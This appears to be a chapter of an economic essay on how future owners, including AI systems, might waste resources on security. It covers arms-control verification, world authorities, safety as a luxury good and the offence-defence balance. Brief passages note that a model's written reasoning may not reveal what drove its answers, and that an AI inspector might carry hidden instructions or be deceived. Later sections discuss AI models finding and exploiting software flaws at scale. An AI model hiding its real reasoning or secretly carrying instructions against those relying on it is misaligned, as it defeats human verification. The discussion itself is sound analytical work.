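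Inspectors also have to notice cheating early enough for the other side to respond. An annual visit might be enough if a country needs five years to build a dangerous arsenal, but it would be almost useless if AI-run factories could build one in two weeks. Small arsenals make this harder, because 100 secret missiles matter more against a rival with 50 than against one with 5,000. Rivals with very productive industries might therefore choose to keep larger arsenals than they would need if cheating took longer.

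### Whether AI would make agreements easier to keep

AI systems might be able to make commitments in a way that people can't, by showing each other their code before making a deal. If system A could see that system B's program would never attack unless attacked first, A would have less reason to arm. In *program games*, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs and act on what it finds, so one player's promise can depend directly on what another is going to do.

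Real AI systems are much harder to read than the short programs in these games. A modern model consists largely of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and its behaviour can be hard to predict from them. Another option is to read the reasoning that a model writes out while it works, but this doesn't always reveal what led to its answer. A rival government would usually have less access to a model than its developers do, so it would have even more trouble confirming that the model would keep a promise.

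Even if A could read B's program perfectly, it would still need to know that B was running that program and had no other systems with different instructions. To check this, A would again have to inspect B's computers. A full copy of the program might also reveal B's military plans and weaknesses, which would recreate the problem of the hidden missiles.

Inspecting computers may be more practical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check whether others are following rules on developing and using large AI systems. These include security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and schemes that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. The checks are meant to confirm that a data centre follows the rules without revealing its secrets. Baker and colleagues think that several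 largely independent methods could eventually make this reliable, but much of the technology does not exist yet or still needs testing against determined cheats.

Their proposals cover large collections of advanced chips, which are expensive and come from few manufacturers. An agreement on drones or ordinary factories would be harder to check because there are more of them and they have many civilian uses. An agreement on AI development could slow a dangerous race but would not necessarily reduce other security costs.

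AI could also do the inspecting. Two rivals could jointly build an AI inspector that searches a military base, reports only whether it contains more than 50 missiles and then erases everything else it learned. Each side would get the assurance it wanted without learning where to aim an attack. Both would have to trust that the inspector had no hidden instructions and that the base's owner could not deceive it. Nobody has shown that this would work between hostile states, but it addresses the problem that Coe and Vaynman consider most important. If it did work, it could make arms control possible in many cases where human inspectors would reveal too much.

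The United States and China have made at least one promise about military AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, according to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

It would be hard to check whether either country was keeping this promise. Inspectors would have to examine the systems that each country uses to command its nuclear forces, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. What they learned might help their own side attack those systems, and either country could change the software after the inspectors left. The promise might make an accidental nuclear war less likely, but it doesn't limit how much either country spends on arms.

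## The view that only a common authority ends the waste

A promise that nobody can enforce gives a rival little reason to disarm. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He thought that people with no common power over them would live in a state of war, where few would farm or build because others could take whatever they produced. His remedy was for everyone to submit to one sovereign. Most people now live under an authority of this kind, but states do not, and the owners of separate galaxies might not either.

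In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) extends the remedy to all of civilisation. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and that people hardly noticed in daily life. A government of the Earth would not count if independent space colonies were within reach. Bostrom argues that a singleton could prevent both arms races and the race for the stars that Hanson describes.

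He also thinks one will more likely than not form eventually, partly because political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international institutions. But as Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that fell apart after a million years would have governed for only a tiny part of the time the Earth has left.

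### Futures that nobody chose

Some people want an authority for reasons beyond waste. Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, considers a future in which competition keeps producing complex and intelligent life but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. He argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits help future beings survive and multiply.

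Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) made this worry widely known. Alexander uses Moloch, the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for competition that makes people give up what they value to avoid losing. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month, so if all the farmers use one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches off the filter earns $999 and leaves the others with $699. Every farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, nobody earns anything. Alexander hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end such competition everywhere.

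Carlsmith thinks the essay doesn't adequately distinguish waste that everyone would like to end from competition that favours some values over others. The difference affects how much force an authority would need. All the fish farmers would vote for an inspector, who would only have to catch cheats. A locust-like owner would resist, so an authority would have to overpower it or stop anyone from creating it.

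Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers had worse diets and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

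In Assadi's account, a world government could prevent an evolutionary future, but so could strong coordination among independent groups or a strong advantage for defence. In the 1970s, for instance, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers' ships could not yet reach them. If humanity needs at least one of these three safeguards to avoid an evolutionary future, and each has a 50% chance of failing even if the others fail, the chance of such a future is at least 12.5%. Assadi gives no estimate of his own. His list also weakens the claim that only a common authority can end the waste, which holds only if defence stays expensive and agreements between equals stay unreliable.

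### How an authority saves resources

Owners who can rely on courts and police have less reason to arm. McBride, Milante and Skaperdas (2010), in *Peace and War with Endogenous State Capacity*, model two rivals who compete for the same income every year. Institutions protect a fraction σ of it, which the two split equally, and they divide the rest according to their arms. In peace, each side then spends

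(1 − σ) × income / 4

Such protection works like the norms of equal division in Skaperdas's model. Protecting 90% of an income of 200 cuts each side's spending on arms from 50 to 5.

A common authority can start small. McBride and colleagues describe how rival clans in late medieval Genoa, after decades of intermittent civil war, hired an outsider each year to administer the city and enforce its laws. This *podestà* brought a few armed men, too few to defeat the other clans even if he sided with one. The clans still kept some forces, but evidently needed fewer.

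Weak protection of income may not be enough for peace, because winning a war would free the victor from paying for arms. Suppose a war would destroy half of one year's income, and both sides value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. The model's conditions then imply that peace can last only if institutions protect about 94% of income.

In the model, the arms share may also fall as rivals grow richer, because they gain more by protecting each additional 1% of their income and so invest more in institutions. Suppose that doubling this investment halves the fraction of income left unprotected. If income rises a hundredfold, the rivals invest ten times as much, and arms might fall from 2% of income to 0.2%. But this assumes that protection costs the same in a rich world as in a poor one. If its price rises in proportion to income, the arms share stays at 2%.

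An authority can also save resources by pooling defence. In the simple version of Grossman and Kim's model, an owner with 100 units has to spend 50 to deter a raider when attack and defence are equally effective per unit. Ten such owners could share one force that protects whichever owner the raider attacks. Because the force only has to be large enough to protect one owner's goods at a time, each owner contributes about 9 units. With a hundred owners, each would contribute about 1 unit.

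This saving depends on the force arriving in time. Help could take 100,000 years to cross a galaxy, so a galaxy-wide authority would have to station guards near every owner, and the cost of the guards would grow with the territory.

### Who pays for the protector

Everyone may want a protector but hope that somebody else will pay for it. In the model by McBride and colleagues, each side bears the full cost of its investment in institutions, but its rival gets half the benefit. If protection depends on investment in the same way as before, both sides would be better off if both invested about 41% more than they choose to.

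Bose (2016), in *Contributing to public defense in a contest model*, examines two sides that can pay for a public force, which joins the defence whenever one attacks the other. The table shows the results of his formulas when the two sides have 100 units between them, all of which can be seized, and decisiveness is 1.

| Richer side's holdings | Cheapest public force that keeps the peace | Total arms without a public force |
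|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 50 |
| 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 40 | 32 |
| 95 | nobody pays for one | 22 |

With a common force, equal sides can each keep 44 units instead of 25, but they can also get stuck in a pattern where neither contributes and both arm. Very unequal sides can end up with a force that uses more resources than the arms it replaces. A side with 90 units provides the whole force because this leaves it with 50, slightly more than the 47 it could expect from a contest. The poorer side keeps its 10 but could have won 22 in a contest. If the richer side has more than about 91 units, it does better by fighting and contributes nothing.

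### When the protector takes

Bose assumes that the force never turns on the people it protects. Skaperdas notes that, apart from social norms, only the threat of lawsuits and jail stops a security firm such as Brinks from extorting its clients. A supreme authority would face no such threat.

*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) models a population of peasants and bandits. In one example without a state, half the people become bandits and each peasant spends half the day on guard, so output is a quarter of what it could be. Villagers can guard their crops more efficiently together, but in a village of fifty each peasant gets only a fiftieth of the benefit from an extra hour on watch. Self-governing groups therefore tend to stay small, which makes them vulnerable to larger predators.

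A ruler can hire enough guards to drive out the bandits, then use them to collect tribute. If he is no better than the bandits at taking crops, total output can rise, but he keeps the gain. A ruler who is better at it may leave the peasants worse off than before. In Konrad and Skaperdas's example, each peasant keeps about 15% of what an undisturbed farmer could produce, compared with 25% under anarchy.

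Competition between rulers doesn't help peasants who can't leave. Each lord hires warriors to hold his borders, and new lords enter until the cost of warriors, guards and courtiers uses up almost everything saved by suppressing banditry. This supports Bostrom's insistence on a single authority at the top, since several would repeat the original problem on a larger scale.

An AI system with no self-interest might protect owners without exploiting them. Assadi suggests that such systems could enforce laws indefinitely, using error correction to preserve their goals and earlier copies to undo any drift. The result would depend on who chose those goals, and rivals might fight over the choice.

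That fight could be expensive. Suppose an authority controls 20% of the world's wealth through taxes, and whoever runs it can spend the money freely. Tullock's formula, with a decisiveness of 1, implies that two factions competing for control would use up 10% of the world's wealth, and ten factions would use up 18%. If the authority controlled all the world's wealth, two factions would use up half of it. Limits on the authority's power would therefore save resources as well as protect liberty. A permanent ruler might end the contest after one round, but rivals would then have even more reason to win that round. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be costly when its opponents are strong, but that trying to prevent one could be costly too.

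### Tyranny and stagnation

A badly run state today may lose people to its neighbours, copy their ideas or fall behind them. Bostrom points out that these checks would disappear under a bad singleton, and that surveillance and other security technologies might keep it in power for ever. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even help it survive. Assadi also mentions Hanson's concern that a world government would decay from within, as firms and legal systems seem to, and that no competitor would exist to replace it.

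How much risk of tyranny is worth taking depends on how much rivalry would waste. Suppose rivalry would waste 10% of the future's value, and an authority would save all of that but might become a tyranny that left the future worthless. The authority would be worth accepting only if the chance of tyranny was below 10%. If rivalry would waste half, the chance could be as high as 50%. Spending on policing lowers these limits, as does the possibility of a tyranny worse than no future at all, while the possibility that an arms race ends in extinction raises them. People who expect defence to require little spending therefore have little reason to accept a world ruler just to save resources.

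Slower growth could also cancel the savings, at least for a time. If an authority freed 10% of income but cut annual growth from 2% to 1.9%, people would be poorer than under rivalry after a little over a century. Over billions of years, slower early growth would matter much less than a permanent halt to growth.

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that unrestrained competition would be very bad, but he also fears an end to learning and experiment. He warns that people who favour more control tend to imagine the ideal version of it and may get a much worse one. He also doubts whether such control is possible, since selection can continue inside any system that tries to suppress it. He tentatively concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least from locust-like values.

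### Stopping a few without ruling everyone

A majority might avoid some of these dangers by restraining only the owners who threaten everyone else, as Christiano suggests. When someone put a similar idea to Carlsmith, he agreed that it would help if only a narrow range of values caused trouble, but said that people would first have to check the other ways competition could disadvantage good values.

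Such a coalition would do best to act early. If locust-like owners held 1% of the world's wealth and put all of it into weapons, the other owners could match them with about 1% of their own wealth. If the locusts' share had grown to 20%, matching them would take a quarter of the others' wealth. But acting early means using force against owners who have not yet harmed anyone. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

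Restraining the locusts would not stop the coalition's members from arming against one another. To prevent that, they would also need to protect each other, perhaps through what Bostrom calls a self-enforcing moral code. Followers of the code would favour one another, and once enough owners had joined, the rest might find it in their interest to join too. If everyone did, and the code was detailed enough to coordinate the whole world, Bostrom would count the result as a singleton, even without a ruler.

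## Whether richer owners spend a larger share on safety

Owners may spend a larger share of their wealth on security as they grow richer, even if the threats they face never get worse. Someone who can afford food but not heating will probably spend a pay rise on heating, while someone with three houses gets little from a fourth but might pay a great deal for ten more years to enjoy the three. Economists call something a *luxury good* if people spend a larger share of their budgets on it as they grow richer, and safety may be one.

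### The value of surviving

Economists have studied this effect most closely in health care. Americans devoted 5.2% of their resources to health in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, asked whether this rise was a sensible response to higher incomes. In their basic model, a person divides resources between consumption, c, and health spending, h. Health spending determines how many years the person can expect to live, and consumption determines the *utility* of each year, or how good it is for the person. Death has a utility of zero. The person chooses the split that maximises expected years of life multiplied by utility per year.

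The same model works for an owner who faces an enemy instead of a disease. Let h be safety spending, p(h) the owner's chance of survival and u(c) its utility if it survives. The owner does best when one more unit of safety would add exactly as much as one less unit of consumption would take away:

p′(h) × u(c) = p(h) × u′(c)

Here p′ and u′ are the gains from one more unit of each kind of spending. Dividing both sides by p(h) × u(c) gives p′/p = u′/u. The left side equals the elasticity of survival divided by h, and the right side equals the elasticity of utility divided by c, so

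h / c = (elasticity of survival to safety spending) / (elasticity of utility to consumption)

Suppose the survival elasticity is 0.05, so that 1% more safety spending raises the chance of survival by 0.05%. Let utility be 1 − 1/c. At c = 1 life is no better than death, and utility never exceeds 1 however much consumption grows. The elasticity of utility is then 1/(c − 1), which falls quickly as c grows. The rule becomes h/c = 0.05 × (c − 1).

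| Consumption (c) | Safety spending (h) | Total resources | Safety's share | Consumption the owner would give up to raise its chance of survival by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5% | 1% |
| 11 | 5.5 | 16.5 | 33% | 9% |
| 101 | 505 | 606 | 83% | 50% |

The share rises only because extra consumption is worth less and less to a rich owner. Consumption itself still grows at every step.

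If utility is proportional to consumption, its elasticity is always 1. Safety spending is then 5% of consumption at every level of wealth, and its share of resources stays just below 5%. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might have utility like this, because the billionth paperclip would matter as much to it as the first. A person who wanted to create as many happy lives as possible might too.

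### Falling returns to safety

The share can keep rising only if safety spending continues to work. Hall and Jones argue that the share spent on health depends on whether the value of extra consumption falls faster than the returns to health care. They estimate that 1% more health spending cuts the death rate by 0.25% to 0.4% in the age groups where health has improved most, but by only about 0.04% among the oldest. If nobody could live past 100 whatever they spent, health spending would stop rising once people reached that age.

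Whether richer owners spend a larger share on safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with γ, the percentage by which the value of one more unit falls when consumption rises by 1%. The utility function 1 − 1/c has a γ of 2, which is also the value in Hall and Jones's main projection. They find that the best share for the United States to spend on health would probably exceed 30% by 2050, with a range of 23% to 45% under different assumptions. But when they set γ close to 1, the best share slowly declines.

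*Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) extends the argument to safety in general, from vaccines to pollution controls, and concludes that a rich society may prefer safety to faster growth in consumption. In Jones's 2013 draft, the result depends on whether γ is greater than 1 + β, where β is the percentage by which the death rate falls when safety spending rises by 1%. If it is, the best policy keeps moving workers and scientists into safety until nearly all of them work there. If γ is smaller, deaths fall faster than the value of each life rises, and safety's share shrinks towards zero.

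Jones estimates β at about 0.29 from trends in American mortality and health spending, so the share should rise if γ is above roughly 1.3. Studies of asset prices and labour supply often find values of γ above 1.5, but some studies of saving suggest a value below 1. Evidence on what people will pay to avoid death is also mixed. Two studies that Jones cites find that the value of a life rises about twice as fast as income over time, but a survey of many studies finds it rises more slowly than income.

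Health spending gives the idea some support, since the share spent on health rose in all 16 rich countries that reported it in both 1971 and 2010. Within the United States, however, health spending rises much less than proportionally with personal income. Hall and Jones think insurance may hide the effect by limiting people's choices. They accept that new treatments have helped to raise spending, but argue that people develop expensive treatments because they value longer lives. The effect is probably real for people at today's incomes, but that is weak evidence about owners who are millions of times richer.

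Security may also have a higher β than medicine. If doubling an owner's defences halved its risk of destruction, β would be 1. With γ at 2, the share spent on safety would then level off instead of rising towards 100%.

### Threats that grow with wealth

Whether returns to safety fall depends largely on what the enemy does. Suppose an enemy spends k on weapons and the owner survives with probability h/(h + k), which is the ratio formula with a decisiveness of 1. The survival elasticity is then k/(h + k). The table shows the best safety share for an owner with utility 1 − 1/c, first when the enemy's spending stays at 0.01 and then when it grows with the owner's wealth.

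| Owner's wealth | Enemy always spends 0.01 | Enemy spends 0.5% of the owner's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 69% |
| 1 million | 9% | 99% |

A rich owner facing a fixed threat is soon almost perfectly safe, and the share of its wealth spent on safety levels off at about 9%. If the threat grows, further spending on safety remains worthwhile. With wealth of 1,000, the owner faces only 5 units of enemy weapons, but its best choice is to spend about 690 on safety. This gives it a 99.3% chance of survival, compared with about 92% if it spent only 6% of its wealth. It has 310 left to consume, and consuming more would hardly improve its life.

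This makes an arms race worse for richer owners. If two equal rivals can each destroy the other and always match each other's spending, the survival elasticity stays at one half. Rivals whose utility is proportional to consumption each spend a third of their resources on safety. Rivals with utility 1 − 1/c each spend 83% of their resources on safety when each consumes 11 units, and each still has only a 50% chance of survival.

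Technology can also increase danger without any enemy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society whose growing technology makes extinction more likely unless people give up some of the consumption it allows. In their model, "safety is a luxury", and once society is rich enough, the best fraction of potential consumption to give up rises towards 100%. Consumption still keeps growing, eventually by 0.8% a year in their illustration, where technology improves by 2% a year.

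Their model assumes that society can always reduce the danger by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. That may be true of accidents, but a rival can answer each new defence with a new weapon. In a 2019 forum thread on an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war "no matter how high consumption levels are". If so, people may spend more on safety as they get richer without becoming any safer.

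All these models describe what owners ought to spend, which may differ greatly from what they do spend. Jones (2025), in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI would be justified in most of the cases he considers, even if people placed no value on future generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing all risks of human extinction or permanent collapse. They think this figure is much too low because it leaves out regulation and work with other aims. But even a figure many times higher could be well short of 1% of GDP.

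### Losing everything or losing part

Richer owners are also less likely to start a war. Jones compares risky research to Russian roulette, with a high chance of making people richer and a small chance of killing them. When γ is above 1, a society that grows rich enough eventually stops taking the risk. The same applies to conquest. Suppose an owner with utility 1 − 1/c could double its consumption by winning a war. It should refuse to fight if its risk of destruction is above about 5% at c = 11, or about 0.5% at c = 101.

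If every owner had such tastes and knew that the others did, attacks for profit might become so rare that nobody needed to spend much on defence. But a rich owner might still attack a rival it feared. An enemy that always wants more would also remain dangerous, and its potential victims would spend a larger share of their wealth on protection as they grew richer.

The luxury effect also depends on the threat being destruction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that it disappears in models where a disaster cuts consumption by a fixed proportion. With utility of 1 − 1/c, for instance, an owner at any level of wealth would give up about 9% of its consumption to avoid a 10% chance of losing half. An owner that fears only partial losses of this kind therefore has no reason to spend a larger share on preventing them as it grows richer.

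A rich owner may be able to turn a threat of destruction into one of partial loss. The owner in the first table with resources of 606 could hide 21 units where no enemy would find them. If it later lost everything else, it could live on the reserve with a utility of 0.95, down from 0.99, so it would have far less reason to spend 505 units defending the rest. This works only if the owner can survive with its reserve, which is probably easier for an AI that can store copies of itself than for a human population on one planet.

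### What security does to growth

When wealth grows fast, the loss from arming instead of investing compounds quickly. Suppose an owner reinvests everything and its wealth grows continuously at 30% a year. If it diverts a tenth of its reinvestment to security, growth falls to 27%. After 30 years its wealth is about 3,300 times its starting level instead of 8,100 times, a loss of 59%.

Insecurity also discourages investment, because people expect to lose part of what they build. *Conflict, Growth and Welfare* (Alptekin and Levine, 2009) describes a model by the economist Francisco Gonzalez in which households invest in production, in defending their own output and in seizing the output of others. With the values from one of its examples, households with secure property reinvest 90% of output in production, and the economy roughly doubles each period. If attack and defence are equally effective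 and decisiveness is 1, the formulas imply that households put 45% of output into production and another 45% into attack and defence. The economy then grows by only 3.5% per period.

In *The use of coercion in society*, Gonzalez notes that studies of many countries link weak protection of property to lower investment and slower growth. Poor countries may also find it harder to pay for good courts and police, so weak protection and poverty probably contribute to each other.

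Faster growth can in turn make conflict worse by giving people more to fight over. Neary and Gonzalez (2004), in *Unpleasant Implications of Insecure Property for Optimal Fiscal Policy and Growth*, find that a government may do best to tax income so that people invest less and consume more now. Gonzalez and Neary (2008), in *Prosperity without conflict*, reach a similar conclusion, but only for countries with sufficiently poor institutions, even though conflict has already made growth there inefficiently slow.

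Results like these can be fragile. Gonzalez also found that a partial improvement in property rights could leave people worse off, because they would invest more in conflict as well as in production. Alptekin and Levine show that this result vanishes if γ is 1.1 instead of 1, or if capital loses 80% of its value each period instead of all of it. This is a reason for caution about slowing growth to reduce conflict, though it doesn't refute the argument about taxes.

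### Loss or delay

A loss of 59% after 30 years may not be permanent. Suppose all the resources the owner could ever reach amount to 8,100 times its starting wealth. It would hold them all after 30 years if it spent nothing on security, and after 33.3 years if it diverted a tenth of its reinvestment to security. The gap would then close, and the spending would have delayed the owner by 3.3 years. Diverting half of reinvestment would double the time to 60 years, but the owner would still end up with all the resources.

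Christiano points out that delays of even a few decades matter little on astronomical timescales. If the owner could use its resources for ten billion years, a delay of 3.3 years would lose it about one part in three billion. This reasoning covers only security spending during the period of growth. An owner that still had to spend a tenth of its resources on defence after claiming everything would keep losing that tenth.

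Competition can also turn a delay in growth into a permanent loss of share. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything, while the other diverts a tenth of its reinvestment to security. If the resources available to both run out in year 30, the first will hold 71% of the total and the second 29%. That division could last indefinitely if defence is cheap from then on. If both had diverted a tenth, they would hold equal shares and have lost only a few years. Each owner therefore has a reason to spend less on security than its rival during a race, but one that spends too little may lose everything to an attack.

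Delay also does more harm if the world stays dangerous in the meantime. In their illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the current risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation at about 0.1% a year. At that rate, another 3.3 years of danger would reduce the expected value of the future by about 0.3%, roughly ten million times the loss from the delay itself. The 2025 version of their paper *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Security spending that slows growth therefore has to reduce the danger by enough to make up for the longer exposure.

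If the danger is temporary, an owner may do best to spend heavily on safety near the start, before becoming rich. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. Full-speed development would take 18 months, and the danger ends when development is complete. Gan finds that the company should do more safety research relative to serving customers early on, because what it learns then reduces all the later risk. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to early safety research lowers that chance to 51%. These percentages follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts.

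Gan also caps the delay that safety work may add to each advance, at 12 months in the main scenario, because a rival could overtake a company that waited longer. Under such a cap, an owner might spend a very large share of its resources on safety for a few years and lose little in the long run. The loss would be far greater if the danger never ended, or if the owner fell so far behind that a rival claimed most of what was left.

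## Whether attack or defence gains more from investment

An owner deciding how much to spend on safety has to allow for enemies who are spending more too. In Grossman and Kim's model, a large advantage for defence keeps security's share of wealth small, but the share falls as wealth grows only if the advantage grows as well. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine when that happens. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the economist Michelle Garfinkel who writes with Skaperdas.)

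The *offence-defence balance* is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. Some definitions treat it as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change a great deal as both sides spend more, even if their technology stays the same. The balance also differs from one kind of attack to another. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) expresses doubt that anyone could define a single balance even for cyberattacks, because the term can refer to how likely attacks are, how much damage they do or how difficult they are.

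### Filling the gaps

Suppose ten mountain passes separate two countries. Each pass has room for 1,000 soldiers from either side, and attackers break through only if they outnumber the defenders there by more than two to one. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. If each country has 1,000 soldiers, the attacker sends all of them to one pass, where they meet 100 defenders. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, 800 get through. If each country has 2,000 soldiers, the attacker fills two passes and 1,200 get through. But if each has 5,000, there are 500 defenders in every pass and nobody gets through.

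In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a single battle, when both sides add soldiers, the attacker benefits at first because it can concentrate its forces where the defence is thin. The defender benefits later, once no thin places remain. Only 1,000 soldiers fit in a pass, so a defender with 5,000 can stop even an attacker with a million, and doesn't need to spend more however rich its enemy becomes. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect, but have not shown, that repeated attacks would usually follow the same pattern.

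They find the same pattern in software. A *zero day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, with neither above N, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero days:

A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws and 10 units of effort on each side, the attacker gets 9 zero days. With 50 units each it gets 25, with 90 it gets 9, and with 100 it gets none. More effort on both sides favours attack until each has found half the flaws, and defence after that. If the two sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the defender does even better.

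Defence eventually wins in both examples because a fully defended point holds and the number of points is limited. Growth can increase that number. An owner who becomes a hundred times richer may run a hundred times as much software, with a hundred times as many flaws. If both sides also search a hundred times as hard, an attacker who used to hold 25 zero-days out of 100 flaws will hold 2,500 out of 10,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that automated search will favour defence in the long run only if it finds flaws faster than programmers add them.

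The period before defence gains the advantage could be expensive. A world moving from cheap attack to cheap defence might have to pass through the middle range that Trager finds worst, where deterrence requires large arsenals and the wars that do break out are large.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI has greatly increased how much attackers and defenders can search software for flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it said could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access through Project Glasswing to companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant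 improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to crash a program or take control of a computer, which is a separate task from finding it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on both. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

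The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 average. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in computing credits, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

Mythos Preview's results differed greatly between two well-tested programs. In curl, a widely used data-transfer tool that other AI scanners had already searched, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would predict this for a program whose defenders have nearly finished searching. But Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Most software gets less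 attention than either program, so extra searching probably still helps attackers there.

Repairing software flaws has proved slower than finding them. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic had also used its model Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

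There is little direct evidence on relative costs. The partners had $100 million in credits, so they used an average of at most $10,000 in credits per flaw to find their first ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic measures repairs in time instead of money, and says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Companies can patch their own code faster. Customers of Anthropic's security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

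Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, so it leaves out the danger from slow repairs. Suppose both sides find 90 of a program's 100 flaws. If the defender repairs its 90 at once, the attacker can use 9 flaws. If the defender has repaired only 30, 70 remain open and the attacker can use 63 of them. An AI model that is especially good at exploiting known flaws makes this delay more dangerous. Epoch AI concludes that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

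Some owners may not keep their defences up to date. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or decades, either because it has to run continuously or because the developer has gone out of business. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's work to organisations with weak security, points out that defenders benefit from more investment only if they invest. These problems would probably shrink in an economy where AI systems wrote, tested and updated all the software, since a repair that now waits for a volunteer might take minutes. Until then, attackers may have years to exploit the weaknesses.

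### Missiles and drones

Missile defence may never reach the stage where extra spending favours the defender. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a ship, which fires D interceptors spread evenly among them. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and any missile that survives hits the ship. The expected number of hits is

A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for missiles that always hit unless they are intercepted. If P, the chance that an interceptor stops a missile, is 90%, then on average one missile gets through when each side fires 10, and 100 get through when each side fires 1,000.

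To keep the expected number of hits at one, the ship needs 10 interceptors against 10 missiles, 200 against 100 and 3,000 against 1,000, so its costs rise slightly faster than the attacker's. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a solid wall of interceptors, which would solve the problem, is possible, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives a larger historical example, the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War programme to shoot down nuclear missiles. The United States invested heavily in it but could not build a defence that would stop every missile.

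Drones may offer defenders better prospects. A defensive drone can hover near the target it protects, coordinate with others and attack several enemies in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the air around that target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it "plausible but far from certain" that larger swarms would eventually favour the defender. They expect attackers to benefit first, because a swarm of cheap drones can overwhelm a target's defences and use up its ammunition.

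Their analysis counts drones but leaves out prices, which could matter just as much. Suppose an attacking drone costs 1 unit and an interceptor missile costs 5. A defender that fires two missiles at each drone spends ten times as much as the attacker. If the defender instead used drones that cost 5 each and destroyed ten attackers before being lost, it would spend half as much as the attacker. If Grossman and Kim's formula applied, full deterrence would then take a third of the defender's resources. Guns or other weapons that fire many cheap shots might lower the cost further.

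### Longer keys and new mathematics

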